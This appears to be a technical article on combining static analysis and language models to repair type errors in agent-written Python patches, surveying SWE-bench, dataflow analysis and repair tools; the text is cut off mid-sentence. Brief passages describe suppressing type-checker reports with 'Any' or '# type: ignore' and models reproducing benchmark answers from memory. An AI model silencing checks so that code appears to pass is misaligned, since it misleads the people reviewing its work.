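# Combining static analysis and language models to repair type and data-structure errors in agent-written code

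## Type errors, data-structure errors and how static analysis finds them

A coding agent is a language model that reads a code repository, edits files and runs tools to complete a programming task. It produces a patch, which is a set of line changes to existing code. Patches are usually written as diffs, which mark removed lines with a minus sign and added lines with a plus sign. Some patches fail because they mishandle the values that flow through the code. For example, a patch might treat text as a number, treat a dictionary as a list, or use a value without checking that it exists. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, has caught such errors in human-written programs for decades. Since 2022, researchers have been combining it with language models that write the fixes.

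### SWE-bench

Much of the evidence about agents' patches comes from one benchmark, *SWE-bench*. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. They selected the merged ones that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests with and without each fix, and kept the 2,294 tasks in which at least one test went from failing to passing.

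The agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests. The code averages 438,000 lines in about 3,000 files, whereas the reference patch (the fix that the developers merged) changes about 33 lines in one or two files on average. To grade the agent's patch, a script applies it and runs the tests that the reference patch turned from failing to passing, plus others that passed both before and after, to catch damage elsewhere. If every test passes, the issue counts as resolved, and the share of issues resolved is the resolution rate. There is no partial credit, so a patch with the right idea but one unconverted string scores the same as no patch. Repairing type errors is appealing partly because a very local correction might be enough to make such a patch pass.

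Researchers often use one of two subsets of SWE-bench. SWE-bench Lite has 300 of the more self-contained bug fixes and is cheaper to run. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks that passed human screening. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks, with three developers reviewing each task. They flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject a valid solution and 38.3% for vague issue descriptions.

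In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the full SWE-bench set. In July 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 96.0% for Claude Opus 5 on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI had by then stopped reporting Verified scores. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently; 59.4% of them had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. Every frontier model that OpenAI probed could also reproduce some reference patches or task details from memory. OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after estimating in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken too. Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026) concludes that no leaderboard should appear without an audit trail.

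In the Pro audit, for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the label that human reviewers chose most often was "low-coverage", meaning that the tests covered too little to catch an incomplete fix. This matters for type errors because a patch that doesn't check for a missing value passes if no test leaves the value out.

### Three faults in a few lines each

Take a wrong conversion first.

```python
def double_order(form):
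    quantity = str(form["quantity"])   # should be int(...)
    return quantity * 2                # an order of 3 becomes "33"
```

Python repeats a string when a program multiplies it by a whole number, so this code runs without an error and returns a meaningless result. If the last line were `quantity + 2`, Python would stop with a `TypeError`.

*PAGENT* (Xue, Uddin and Wang, 2025) describes a messier, real case from the machine-learning library scikit-learn. The paper presents a repair layer, a separate program that takes an agent's finished patch and returns a corrected one. In this case, users passed scikit-learn columns from pandas, a library for tables, in number formats that allow missing entries. When these columns were converted to NumPy arrays, they took on the catch-all type "object", and scikit-learn rejected them as a mixture of types. The reference patch passes the data through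 `check_array`, scikit-learn's own conversion function. The agent AutoCodeRover instead replaced three type names with three others by hand. Xue and colleagues object that such a list does not generalise to the other extension types in pandas.

A data-structure error is code that assumes the wrong container, nesting, keys, columns or dimensions:

```python
def first_author(paper):
    return paper["authors"][0]         # expects a list of names
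```

If `authors` is the string `"Ada Lovelace"`, the function returns `"A"`. If it is a dictionary such as `{"lead": "Ada Lovelace"}`, Python raises a `KeyError`, and an empty list raises an `IndexError`.

In an issue from sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics, a function that tests whether a matrix is upper triangular wrongly assumed that the matrix was square. The function reads the entries below the diagonal, so in a matrix with four rows and two columns it looked for three entries in the fourth row, which has only two. The reference patch capped the column index in this function and in a related function with the same flaw. Patches from two agent systems, SWE-agent and Agentless, fixed only the first function. Xue and colleagues classify this case as an edge case rather than a data-structure error, which shows that the boundary between the two categories is not sharp.

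Missing validation is the absence of a check that a value exists and has the expected form:

```python
def greeting(users, user_id):
    user = users.get(user_id)          # None if the id is absent
    return "Hello " + user["name"]     # TypeError when user is None
```

`None` is Python's marker for "no value", and `get` returns it when a dictionary lacks the key. Writing `users[user_id]` instead would raise a `KeyError` one line earlier. A missing check for `None` does not always cause a crash. In the web framework Django, the login code queried the database even when it had no username. The reference patch, which OpenAI reprints because GPT-5.2 could reproduce it, adds two lines that return early if the username or the password is `None`.

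These faults don't show up until the affected line runs with an input that triggers them. Even then, the error appears where the program misuses the value, which may be several functions away from the line that produced it. In the `"33"` and `"A"` cases, the program raises no error and produces a wrong result, which the tests may not check.

### Static, dynamic and gradual typing

Type errors are discovered late in Python because the language is dynamically typed. Each value carries its type, and Python checks it only when an operation runs. In a statically typed language such as Java, a type checker examines the program before it runs, and a program with a type error normally does not run. Gradual typing lies between the two, letting programmers annotate some variables, parameters and return values with types and leave the rest unannotated, while a checker examines what it can.

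Python has had a syntax for type annotations since 2015. They are optional, and Python does not enforce them at run time (Chow, Di Grazia and Pradel, *PyTy*, 2024). Separate tools such as mypy, Pyright and Pyre check them. These tools implement somewhat different rules, so one may report an error that another does not.

In the Python typing specification's *Type system concepts*, an ordinary type stands for a set of values. `bool` is the set of `True` and `False`, `str` is the set of all strings, and the union `str | None` is all strings together with `None`. Reading an attribute or calling a method is a type error unless every value in the set has that attribute or method. This one rule does much of the work in finding missing checks. With annotations, `greeting` would begin like this:

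```python
def greeting(users: dict[int, dict[str, str]], user_id: int) -> str:
```

Now `users.get(user_id)` has the type `dict[str, str] | None`. Looking up `"name"` in `None` is an error, so the checker reports the last line before the program runs. The variable `user` needs no annotation because the checker works out its type from the call, a step called type inference.

Where the type is unknown, Python's type system has a special type, `Any`. It is easy to confuse with `object`, the set of all Python values, and the two behave in opposite ways. A checker permits hardly any operation on an `object`, because few operations work on everything. On an `Any` it permits nearly everything, because the unknown type might be one for which the operation is fine. mypy's *Dynamically typed code* illustrates the consequence with an example much like this one:

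```python
from typing import Any

count = 1          # inferred as int
raw: Any = "x"
count = raw        # no report
count += 1         # no report, and a TypeError at run time
```

`Any` also spreads. An attribute of an `Any` value is usually `Any` too, and so is the result of calling it. A parameter without an annotation counts as `Any`, a bare `list` counts as a list of `Any`, and libraries without type information introduce more `Any` values. If a function has no annotations, mypy by default does not check its body. Its manual warns that a first run on existing code will "most likely report little to no errors", and describes this as a feature because it lets a team adopt the tool gradually. Pyre's default is similar. The unannotated `greeting` above would therefore pass despite its bug. A clean report is less informative when type coverage, the share of a codebase with declared types,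 is low.

`Any` is the best-known escape hatch, a construct that exempts code from type checking. Another is a comment such as `# type: ignore`, which suppresses the report on its line. Both have legitimate uses, such as when code is too dynamic for the checker to follow, but they also let a person or a model suppress a report without fixing the fault. When Chow and colleagues collected examples of how developers fix type errors, they had to discard the commits that only added such comments.

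The rules also change between versions. For a dictionary with values of type `Any`, older versions of mypy inferred the type `Any` for `d.get("x", None)` and reported no error. Newer versions infer `Any | None` and report an error if a function declared to return `int` returns the result. Version 2.0, released in May 2026, changed more defaults, including one that affects inference from assignments in other scopes (mypy, 2026). Comparisons of type-error counts across studies need to account for these changes.

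### From text to control flow graph

To infer the type of a variable that different branches set differently, a tool needs to know which statements can run after which. It works this out in two steps.

A parser first turns the code into a syntax tree, which shows how each statement breaks into parts. For `name = user["name"]`, the top node is an assignment. Its children are the variable `name` and a lookup, whose own children are the variable `user` and the string `"name"`. The usual form, the abstract syntax tree, drops comments and spacing, while a concrete syntax tree keeps them. *Automated Type Annotation in Python Using Large Language Models* (Bharti, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) puts a concrete syntax tree into the model's prompt next to the code.

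The tree does not directly give the order of execution. A loop body appears in it once, though it may run a thousand times or never. So the tool derives a control flow graph from the tree. Each node is a statement (or a stretch of statements without a branch), and an arrow leads from a node to every node that can run immediately after it. Here is a small function with its nodes numbered:

```python
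def last_heading(lines: list[str]) -> str:
    heading = None                     # node 1
    for line in lines:                 # node 2
        if line.startswith("#"):       # node 3
            heading = line.strip()     # node 4
    return heading.upper()             # node 5
```

Node 1 leads to node 2. Node 2 leads to node 3 if a line remains and to node 5 otherwise. Node 3 leads to node 4 if the line starts with `#` and back to node 2 otherwise. Node 4 leads back to node 2.

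### Reaching definitions, worked by hand

What can `heading` be at node 5? The standard method for such questions is an analysis called reaching definitions. A definition is an assignment to a variable. It reaches a node if some path through the graph leads from the assignment to that node without passing another assignment to the same variable. For every node n the analysis computes two sets, the definitions in force just before n and those in force just after it:

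```
IN[n]  = union of OUT[p] over all predecessors p of n
OUT[n] = GEN[n] ∪ (IN[n] − KILL[n])
```

GEN[n] contains the definitions that n makes. KILL[n] contains the other definitions of the same variable, which n overwrites. A definition that holds after any of the preceding nodes may hold on arrival at n, which then removes the definitions it overwrites and adds the ones it makes.

`last_heading` has two definitions of `heading`, d1 (the `None` at node 1) and d4 (the string at node 4). The loop makes the equations circular, since IN[2] depends on OUT[4], which depends on IN[4], which depends indirectly on OUT[2]. To solve them, the analysis starts with every set empty and applies the equations to nodes 1 to 5 in order, then repeats until a pass changes none of the sets.

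| Node | GEN | KILL | IN, pass 1 | OUT, pass 1 | IN, pass 2 | OUT, pass 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d1 | d4 | ∅ | d1 | ∅ | d1 |
| 2 | ∅ | ∅ | d1 | d1 | d1, d4 | d1, d4 |
| 3 | ∅ | ∅ | d1 | d1 | d1, d4 | d1, d4 |
| 4 | d4 | d1 | d1 | d4 | d1, d4 | d4 |
| 5 | ∅ | ∅ | d1 | d1 | d1, d4 | d1, d4 |

After the first pass, only `None` appears to reach node 5, because the calculation handled node 2 before node 4 had contributed anything. In the second pass, IN[2] is the union of OUT[1], OUT[3] and OUT[4], which now includes d4, so d4 reaches node 5. A third pass changes nothing, so this is the solution. The procedure always stops because the sets can only grow and a program has finitely many definitions.

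The analysis can infer types from these definitions. d1 assigns `None` and d4 assigns the result of `strip`, which is a string, so at node 5 `heading` has the type `str | None`. `None` has no `upper` method, so the program crashes whenever the input contains no line starting with `#`. The analysis finds this crash, which a test file with a single heading would not reveal.

### False alarms and missed errors

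Reaching definitions treats every path in the graph as one that the program might take. Some are impossible:

```python
def shout(found: bool) -> str:
    label = None
    if found:
        label = "ada"
    if found:
        return label.upper()           # reported, wrongly
    return ""
```

The graph contains a path that skips the first `if` body and enters the second. No run can follow this path, since `found` does not change in between, but the checker reports an error because `None` reaches the call along it. Practical checkers do use some conditions to refine types. After a line such as `if label is None: return ""`, they remove `None` from the type of `label`, which is called narrowing. However, they do not generally track how one variable's value depends on another's. Annotating a correct program can also produce errors when the type system cannot express the program's behaviour,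 according to the Python typing specification.

Type checkers also miss errors. `Any` hides some, as does code that creates attributes while it runs. Many more involve properties that ordinary types don't describe. `list[str]` does not record the list's length, `dict[str, int]` does not record which keys are present, and the usual type of a matrix does not record its dimensions. A type checker would have reported no errors in the sympy function, because its indices were integers, as they should be.

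Better engineering can reduce missed errors and false alarms but cannot eliminate both. Rice's theorem, from 1953, implies that no algorithm can correctly answer a non-trivial question about program behaviour for every program, so designers have to choose which mistakes to allow. A sound analysis never misses an error of the kind it looks for, but it raises false alarms because it must allow for paths and values that never occur. Python type checkers are unsound by design, since the `Any` type exists to suppress errors about unannotated code.

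Even a perfect type checker would miss some bugs, because a program can respect every type and still do the wrong thing. Chow and colleagues show a bug in which a drawing function is called with the scale and the texture in the wrong order. The checker catches it because a number is not a texture, but it would not catch a swapped width and height, since both are numbers. Results from their repair tool give a rough idea of how often repaired code passes the checker but is still wrong. On 281 real type errors, the tool found a change that removed the error in 85.4% of cases, and its suggestion was identical to the developer's fix in 54.4%. Some of the other changes will be acceptable alternatives, so the 31-point difference is an upper limit on how often the tool removed the error with a wrong repair.

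### Facts from the analysis, intent from the model

When there is no heading, a repaired `last_heading` could return an empty string, raise an error with a clear message, or return `None` and declare that it may do so, which passes the problem to its callers. Any of these, done properly, would pass the check at node 5, and each is right in some program. The analysis shows that `None` can reach node 5 and that it comes from node 1, but it doesn't show what the function should do with a file that has no headings. That answer is in the issue text, the documentation, the names and the conventions of the surrounding code, all of which a language model can read to make a guess.

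Developers' own repairs fit this division. In a preliminary study of 125 developer fixes, Chow and colleagues found that the checker's message contained the type the developer used in 89 cases (71.2%). More than half of the fixes were on the line the checker reported. But developers fixed the same class of error in different ways. They changed the returned value in a function that was declared to return a string but returned `-1`, and changed the declaration in one that was declared to return optional text but could also return a file path. Chow and colleagues concluded that hand-written rules for choosing between such fixes would be laborious and fragile, so they trained a model instead.

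The simplest way to combine static analysis with a language model is a loop. Bharti and colleagues have a model annotate Python code, run mypy on the result, and return any error messages to the model for another try, up to ten times. With GPT-4.1-mini, about 88.6% of 6,000 code snippets ended with no mypy errors, while 70.5% of the annotations matched the reference data. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first counts snippets and the second counts annotations, and a mismatch with the reference can be harmless. Still, mypy could only check whether the annotations were consistent with the code, and a model that annotated everything as `Any` would easily pass that check.

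## 2022 to 2024: repairing type errors that people wrote

Before coding agents became common, researchers built specialized tools to repair type errors in code that people had written. Each tool starts from one known error, generates candidate patches and keeps one that passes some check. PyTER uses hand-written rules, TypeFix combines rules mined from past fixes with a language model, and PyTy uses a trained model and a type checker. Researchers have since turned to general coding agents, which try to fix type errors along with other kinds of bugs. According to *BenchChecker* (2026), one such agent, TRAE, resolved 394 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The older experiments remain useful because they measured type-error repair separately from other bug fixing.

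An error from scrapy, a library for collecting data from websites, shows how the three tools differ. In simplified form, the code prepares a username and password for a proxy server:

```python
user_pass = '%s:%s' % (user, password)   # text
creds = b64encode(user_pass).strip()     # TypeError: b64encode needs bytes
request = 'Basic ' + creds               # text + bytes: also a TypeError
```

Python treats text and raw bytes as different types, and `b64encode` accepts only bytes. The last line contains a second error, which appears only when the program gets past the line before it. The developers wrapped the whole first string in `to_bytes`, scrapy's conversion function, and changed `'Basic '` to `b'Basic '`.

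### PyTER: comparing failing and passing runs

Oh and Oh (2022), in *PyTER*, presented the first tool for repairing a wide range of type errors in real Python programs. It needs at least one test that triggers the error and some tests that pass. Their own example is this program:

```python
def main(x, y, z):
    if z:
        return foo(x, z, y)
    if y:
        return foo(y, x, z)
    return y

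def foo(a, b, c):
    d = b + c
    e = a + d                            # TypeError when a is a string
    return a + c + e
```

The calls `main("0", 1, 1)` and `main(1, "0", 0)` crash, while `main(0, 0, 0)` works. PyTER collects the variables that appear on the way to the crash and records their types during the failing runs. It then needs their types when the program works. The passing run provides those types for `x`, `y` and `z`, but it never enters `foo`.

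PyTER fills the gap with static analysis. Ordinary type inference would help little with `a + d`, because `a` could have almost any type that supports addition. PyTER therefore assumes that only one variable has the wrong type. If `d` is correctly an integer, then `a + d` works only when `a` is an integer too. When several types are possible, PyTER picks the one that the program uses most often for that variable.

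| Variable | Types in failing runs | Types when the program works | Equal pairs | Unequal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `a` | str | int | 0 | 1 |
| `x`, `y` | int, str | int | 1 | 1 |
| `z`, `b`, `c`, `d` | int | int | 1 | 0 |

For each variable, PyTER pairs every type in the second column with every type in the third. The variable with the fewest equal pairs is the most suspicious, and the number of unequal pairs breaks ties. Here that variable is `a`, so PyTER starts with `foo`. Conventional fault localisation, which counts how many failing and passing tests run each line, would rate `main` and `foo` equally suspicious.

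PyTER builds the repair from one of nine templates, which are code fragments with slots for types, values or statements. Researchers call this approach template-based repair. Some templates convert the value, some handle the wrong type separately (for instance by returning a default), and some add a type check to an existing condition. Since `a` has exactly one wrong type and one right type, PyTER tries a conversion first and inserts `if isinstance(a, str): a = int(a)` before the failing line. It then runs the tests. If a candidate fixes some of the failing tests and breaks no others, PyTER keeps it and looks for a further edit.

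Oh and Oh evaluated PyTER on TypeBugs, a dataset they built by searching popular GitHub projects for pull requests that mentioned `TypeError`. They kept 93 errors, from 15 projects, that came with a developer's fix and a test triggering the error. PyTER found a patch that passed the tests for 58 of them. Oh and Oh compared these patches with the developers' fixes by hand and judged 45 to be equivalent, or 48.4% of all the errors. Without the static inference and the type-based ranking, the same templates produced only 23 correct fixes, about half as many.

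To check whether a patch passed the tests, Oh and Oh ran only the tests in the same files as the failing ones, about 92 passing tests per error, because the full suite of pandas has some 170,000 tests and takes more than a day. The 48.4% probably also overstates how well PyTER works, because they derived its templates from a study of developers' patches that included TypeBugs. On 57 type errors from BugsInPy, an existing collection of Python bugs, PyTER's patches passed the tests for 28 and matched the developer's fix for 18 (31.6%). Oh and Oh attribute the drop to other bugs that accompany the type errors in that collection.

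A repair tool can find a better fix than the developer's. In one scikit-learn error, the program chose between two functions that needed text, and the one it called received bytes. The developer added a conversion inside that function. PyTER put the conversion in the calling code, just before the call, which protected both functions.

PyTER failed on 87 errors across the two datasets. The correct patch only converted a wrong type to a right one in 17 of these. Most of the others needed something that no template provides, such as a new argument or a statement unrelated to types. The scrapy error, one of the 17, needs changes on two lines at once, and PyTER's analysis handles built-in conversions such as `int` and `str` but not a project's own `to_bytes`.

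### TypeFix: templates mined from past fixes

Peng, Gao and colleagues (2023) report in *Domain Knowledge Matters* that the nine templates fit the developer's fix for only 46 of 109 errors. Their tool TypeFix, which they presented at the software engineering conference ICSE in April 2024, extracts its templates from past fixes instead.

TypeFix uses 10,981 fixes from merged pull requests that contained the phrase "fix type error". It parses the code before and after each fix into syntax trees and removes whatever the two trees share, which leaves the edit. It also stores the rest of the edited statement and any nearby statements that use the same variables, because these indicate where such an edit belongs.

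TypeFix then merges similar fixes into more general ones. Two made-up fixes illustrate the step:

```
path        ->  str(path)              # one past fix
title       ->  to_text(title)         # another
VARIABLE    ->  FUNCTION(VARIABLE)     # the two merged
EXPRESSION  ->  FUNCTION(EXPRESSION)   # merged with fixes to longer code
```

In each round it takes the most similar candidates and puts gaps where they differ. It generalises the surrounding code first and the edit last, to keep as much detail in the edit as possible. The result is a set of trees with general templates at the roots and specific ones at the leaves.

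To repair a new error, TypeFix searches each tree from the root down for the most specific templates that fit the buggy lines. Among alternative edits to the same code pattern, it ranks the most common first. It also favours templates with few gaps, because they leave less for the model to fill in. Applying a template to the buggy code produces a prompt with gaps, which CodeT5, a code model with 220 million parameters, fills. TypeFix then runs the tests on the completed code.

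For the scrapy error, a mined template wraps the whole string in a function call:

```python
user_pass = ____('%s:%s' % (user, password))
```

CodeT5 fills the gap with `to_bytes`, and the result matches the developers' change to that line. The fix from OpenAI's much larger Codex model also involves bytes, but it converts `user` and `password` separately, which does not help because the formatting operation produces text regardless of its inputs. PyTER's patch for the same error converts `creds` from bytes to text, but the program crashes in the call that produces `creds`, before the conversion can run.

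TypeFix had an easier task here than PyTER had in 2022. Peng and colleagues split commits that fixed several type errors into separate tasks, so TypeFix only had to make the change to `user_pass`. TypeFix is also given the buggy lines, whereas PyTER has to find them.

After splitting commits and removing duplicates, Peng and colleagues had 109 errors from TypeBugs and 54 from BugsInPy. TypeFix produced patches that passed the tests for 76 of the 109 TypeBugs errors and correct patches for 55, with correctness again judged by manual comparison with the developer's fix. On this version of the data, PyTER produced 41 correct patches and Codex 39. On BugsInPy, TypeFix produced 26 correct patches, PyTER 15 and Codex 17.

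The most informative comparison is with CodeT5 alone, which correctly repaired 19 of the 109 errors when asked to rewrite the buggy line without a template. Adding templates nearly tripled the number of correct repairs, while the number of wrong patches that passed the tests hardly changed, from 22 to 21. Codex's test-passing patches were still more often correct on TypeBugs, at 85% compared with 72% for TypeFix.

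PyTER, which uses hand-written templates, correctly fixed 10 TypeBugs errors that TypeFix did not fix with its mined ones. TypeFix had a fitting template for 83 of the 109 errors but fixed only 55. For one pandas error, the right template added a condition to an `if` statement, but CodeT5 did not generate `is_scalar`, the pandas function that the condition needed.

### PyTy: training on the checker's reports

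PyTER and TypeFix both depend on tests. PyTy, a tool by Chow and colleagues, instead repairs errors that a type checker reports, so it doesn't need a failing run. It learns from errors paired with their fixes, and collecting these pairs was a large part of the work.

Chow and colleagues ran the type checker Pyre before and after thousands of commits and found 32,330 errors that disappeared. A commit usually contains unrelated edits too, so they reduced each one by delta debugging, which splits the edits into groups, applies one group at a time, reruns the checker and continues with a group that still removes the error. They then kept only fixes that changed at most three lines, were close to the reported error, and did not just delete code or suppress the report. This left 2,766 pairs of errors and fixes from 176 repositories, including 281 set aside for testing.

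Chow and colleagues started with a model that had already learned to repair JavaScript from about 105,000 examples, then trained it on the Python pairs. The model receives the class of error, the checker's message, the reported line and the few lines of code to edit, and produces up to 50 candidate replacements. PyTy runs Pyre on the candidates and returns the first one that removes the reported error without causing a new one.

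PyTy would do nothing for scrapy's code if the enclosing function had no annotations, because Pyre skips such functions by default. If someone annotated `user` and `password` as strings, Pyre should report that `b64encode` received a string instead of bytes. A candidate such as `b64encode(user_pass.encode())` would remove this report, and PyTy would accept it. The program would then crash on the next line, at `'Basic ' + creds`. Pyre reports that as a separate error, which would need a separate repair.

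PyTy removed 85.4% of the errors, in large part because it could try more than one candidate fix for each. Its first candidate removed the error in 50.9% of cases and was identical to the developer's fix in 37.7%. The reported 54.4% of identical fixes appears to count a match anywhere among the 50 candidates, although a user gets only the first one that satisfies the checker. If so, the returned fix differs from the developer's more often than the gap between 85.4% and 54.4% suggests. GPT-4 removed 39.1% of the errors in the same test, but that comparison is now years out of date.

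A fix from PyTy can pass the type checker and still be wrong. One program assigned a new user object to a global variable called `Bot`, and the declared types did not match. The developer fixed this by adding an assertion that the object had the right type. PyTy instead changed the assignment to `new_Bot = new`, which satisfied Pyre but left `Bot` with its old value. Chow and colleagues suggest running the tests as an additional check. Still, developers merged 20 of the 30 pull requests that the researchers submitted with PyTy's fixes, and another six were open when the paper appeared.

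PyTy and PyTER address almost entirely different errors. Only 16 of the 93 TypeBugs errors lie in annotated functions, and Pyre reported none of the ones that PyTER had fixed. PyTER's templates could express the fix for only 15 of PyTy's 281 test errors. Many of the rest need a new annotation, such as `Optional[str]` in place of `str`. Python ignores annotations at run time in ordinary code, so such a repair helps maintainers but would rarely make a failing test pass.

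Later work has extended the approach to other kinds of report. *Automating Just-In-Time Python Type Annotation Updating* (2026) targets annotations that a code change has made outdated. It states that the earlier tools treat annotations as correct, which is not quite true of PyTy. *CodeCureAgent*, by Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), covers static-analysis warnings in general, and *LLM-Based Repair of Static Nullability Errors* (2025) covers errors involving null values.

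### Three measures of success

The results of the three tools are easy to misread because "repaired" can mean that the checker no longer reports the error, that the tests pass, or that the fix matches the developer's.

| Tool and dataset | Errors | Error gone | Tests pass | Matches the developer's fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTER, TypeBugs | 93 | not reported separately | 58 (62.4%) | 45 (48.4%) |
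| PyTER, BugsInPy | 57 | not reported separately | 28 (49.1%) | 18 (31.6%) |
| TypeFix, TypeBugs after splitting | 109 | not reported separately | 76 (69.7%) | 55 (50.5%) |
| TypeFix, BugsInPy after splitting | 54 | not reported separately | 41 (75.9%) | 26 (48.1%) |
| PyTy, its own test set | 281 | 240 (85.4%) | not run | 153 (54.4%) |

Even the last column mixes two standards. For PyTER and TypeFix, a person judged whether the patch behaves like the developer's. For PyTy, the patch had to match the developer's text exactly, so a correct fix with a different variable name did not count. The tools were also tested on different errors, so the similar percentages do not show that they are about equally good.

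*Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course* (2026) confuses these measures. It tests language models on type errors in students' OCaml programs and concludes that they fall short of PyTy, which it credits with 85.4% "accuracy". That figure is the share of error reports that disappeared after a repair, so the `Bot` repair would also count as a success.

SWE-bench's resolution rate is the share of issues for which a tool's patch passes the tests. On TypeBugs and BugsInPy, between 22% and 37% of the test-passing patches from PyTER and TypeFix were wrong on closer inspection. Those percentages may not apply to agents, because PyTER and TypeFix try many candidates until one passes, which favours patches that merely fit the tests.

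### Letting a language model write the tests

All of these tools start from a failing test or a checker's report. An agent's patch may come with neither, because the agent does not see SWE-bench's grading tests and a checker finds little in unannotated code. Tests are often scarcer in ordinary projects. Chow and colleagues cite a survey of 22,000 Python projects with a median test coverage of 3.7%.

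*PySTAAR* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o to supply the missing tests. The model reads a file or function, picks out lines that are likely to raise a type error, and writes tests that should fail at those lines and tests that should pass. PyTER then compares types, locates the fault and writes the repair from its 2022 templates. PySTAAR accepts a patch if the type error disappears when the tests run and the function still returns the same type as before.

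PySTAAR was tried on part of CrowdQuake, a South Korean earthquake-monitoring system, with 16,316 lines of code and no test suite. It reported 49 type errors and repaired 46 of them (93.9%). This is a weaker measure than any in the table above, because the model wrote the tests and there were no developers' fixes to compare with. One of the seven errors with published details counts as repaired although no patch for it passed validation. PySTAAR also repaired one known error in each of three open-source projects. The right patch ranked first for two of these errors and within the top five for the third.

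The CrowdQuake result also depends on whether the 49 errors were real. A test can easily provoke a `TypeError` by passing a value that the function would never receive in practice. *Reflective Unit Test Generation for Precise Type Error Detection* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from pandas in which a model's test passed in an array with a missing number. In the real program, an earlier check would have rejected that array. Repairing such an error adds a needless conversion or check to working code.

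Yang and colleagues' own tool, RTED, reduces these false alarms by following the chain of calls that leads to a function. It works backwards from the suspicious operation and infers at each step which inputs the caller could pass on. It then writes a test for the first function in the chain, and further model calls check whether any resulting crash is realistic. On 69 known type errors from TypeBugs and BugsInPy, RTED exposed 34 and raised 13 false alarms. Without the final check, the share of its alarms that were genuine fell from 78% to 48% on BugsInPy and from 69% to 51% on TypeBugs. Yang and colleagues could still reproduce only these 69 errors, because some packages that the old projects need are no longer available or conflict with one another.

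Generated tests can therefore replace the known failing run, though they are less reliable. In the RTED experiment, a test counted as a true detection if it raised a type error on the buggy version and none on the fixed version. This criterion can't be applied while an agent is still working on an issue, because there is no fixed version of its patch to compare against.

### One local fault in an otherwise correct program

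The three tools also assume that the fault is small and in one place. PyTER's formal description allows only a single type error, TypeFix's benchmark separates multiple errors, and PyTy's training data contain only short edits near the report. Some agents' patches fit this pattern, such as one with a single missing conversion, but in the sympy issue about triangular matrices, SWE-agent and Agentless fixed only one of the two faulty functions. A tool that makes one local repair per error would need separate evidence of the fault in the second function.

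Agents' patches most seriously violate the assumption that the rest of the program is correct. Without that assumption, even a good repair can be useless. In another scrapy bug, PyTER correctly converted text to bytes, but the tests still failed because a loop further down called the wrong method. Developers had introduced both of those faults into a mature program. An agent that misunderstands an issue can get the whole patch wrong, and then there may be no type error to find.

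A wrong patch can also cause the analysis to infer the wrong type. PyTER infers the correct type from passing runs and from the other variables, which it assumes are correct. Code that an agent has just written has no earlier passing runs, and its variables may share one mistake. For example, if an order quantity should be a number but the new code treats it as text in three places and as a number in one, PyTER would change the one correct line to match the three wrong ones, because it favors the most common type.

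An agent's patch gives a repair tool one advantage, because the diff shows which lines are new. If an error appears only after the patch, the tool can start searching in those lines. This helps only if the agent edited the right part of the program. *BenchChecker* examined 30 bugs that leading models consistently failed to fix, even though it classed the fixes as ones the models had already seen. In 16 of them, the models had failed to find the faulty code, so correcting the types in the lines they changed would not have fixed the bug.

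## How often agents' patches fail because of types: the failure studies from 2025 on

A repair layer for type errors can only fix patches that fail because of type errors, so its value depends on how common those failures are. In June 2025, Xue and colleagues reported the figure that motivated PAGENT, 37.34%, but a table in the same paper supports only about 13%. Most later studies of agents' failures don't count type faults separately. In one that does, from November 2026, they make up about 2.5% of the problems collected, or 19% if every data-handling fault and missing check is included.

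### Seven agents and 114 unsolved issues

Xue and colleagues picked seven agents available in October 2024, among them AutoCodeRover, Agentless, Aider and SWE-agent. All ran on GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest resolved 30.7% of the issues in SWE-bench Lite and the weakest 11.7%. All seven failed on 114 of the 300 issues, which makes 798 failed patches.

For each patch, GPT-4o received the issue, the reference patch, the agent's patch and the test output. It wrote a report on why the tests failed, how the two patches differed and what knowledge the agent lacked. Twenty-nine cases were too long for the model. The researchers reviewed the other 769 by hand, starting from GPT-4o's reports, and identified six categories of failure.

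The type category covers wrong or incomplete conversions, mishandled data structures and missing type validation. Another category covers patches based on a misreading of the surrounding code. In one sympy issue, a function should have merged certain factors of a polynomial, but AutoCodeRover's patch made it split them further. The sympy matrix issue described earlier belongs to the category for error handling and edge cases. The remaining categories are failure to use the project's own helper functions, incompatibility with other versions of a library, and poor performance.

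### A pandas column that scikit-learn rejected

The paper's example of a type failure is the scikit-learn issue described earlier, number 25638, in which pandas columns that allow missing entries turned into `object` arrays. pandas calls such column types "nullable". One of them is `Int64`, the counterpart of NumPy's plain `int64`. In simplified form, the reference patch and the patches from AutoCodeRover and another agent, Moatless, look like this:

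```python
# reference patch
y = check_array(y, dtype=None, **options)

# AutoCodeRover
plain = {"Int64": "int64", "Float64": "float64", "boolean": "bool"}
y = y.astype(plain.get(y.dtype.name, y.dtype.name))

# Moatless
if y.dtype.name in plain:
    y = y.to_numpy()
```

AutoCodeRover's list has no entry for `Int32`, another of pandas' nullable types, so an `Int32` column keeps its type and the original error returns. If an `Int64` column has a missing entry, the conversion itself raises an error because `int64` cannot represent a missing value.

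Moatless relies on the same three names. Its conversion also achieves nothing, because in the pandas versions of the time `to_numpy()` converted nullable columns to `object` arrays unless the caller asked for another type, and that conversion caused the bug.

The reference patch uses `check_array` to inspect the column and choose a suitable NumPy type, without naming any pandas types. If that fails, the patch calls `check_array` again with the type explicitly set to `object` (in a line omitted above). If support for a column type is later added to `check_array`, that type will work here without a further change.

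A type checker would probably not have led an agent to this fix. The program sets a column's element type at runtime, so mypy normally can't distinguish an `Int64` column from an `int64` column. The agents needed to know that `check_array` existed, and the failure could just as well count as neglect of the project's own helper functions. PAGENT failed on this issue too.

### 13% or 37%

The paper gives the size of each category twice, once as percentages in the text and once as a table of counts for each agent. Adding up the counts gives a very different picture from the percentages:

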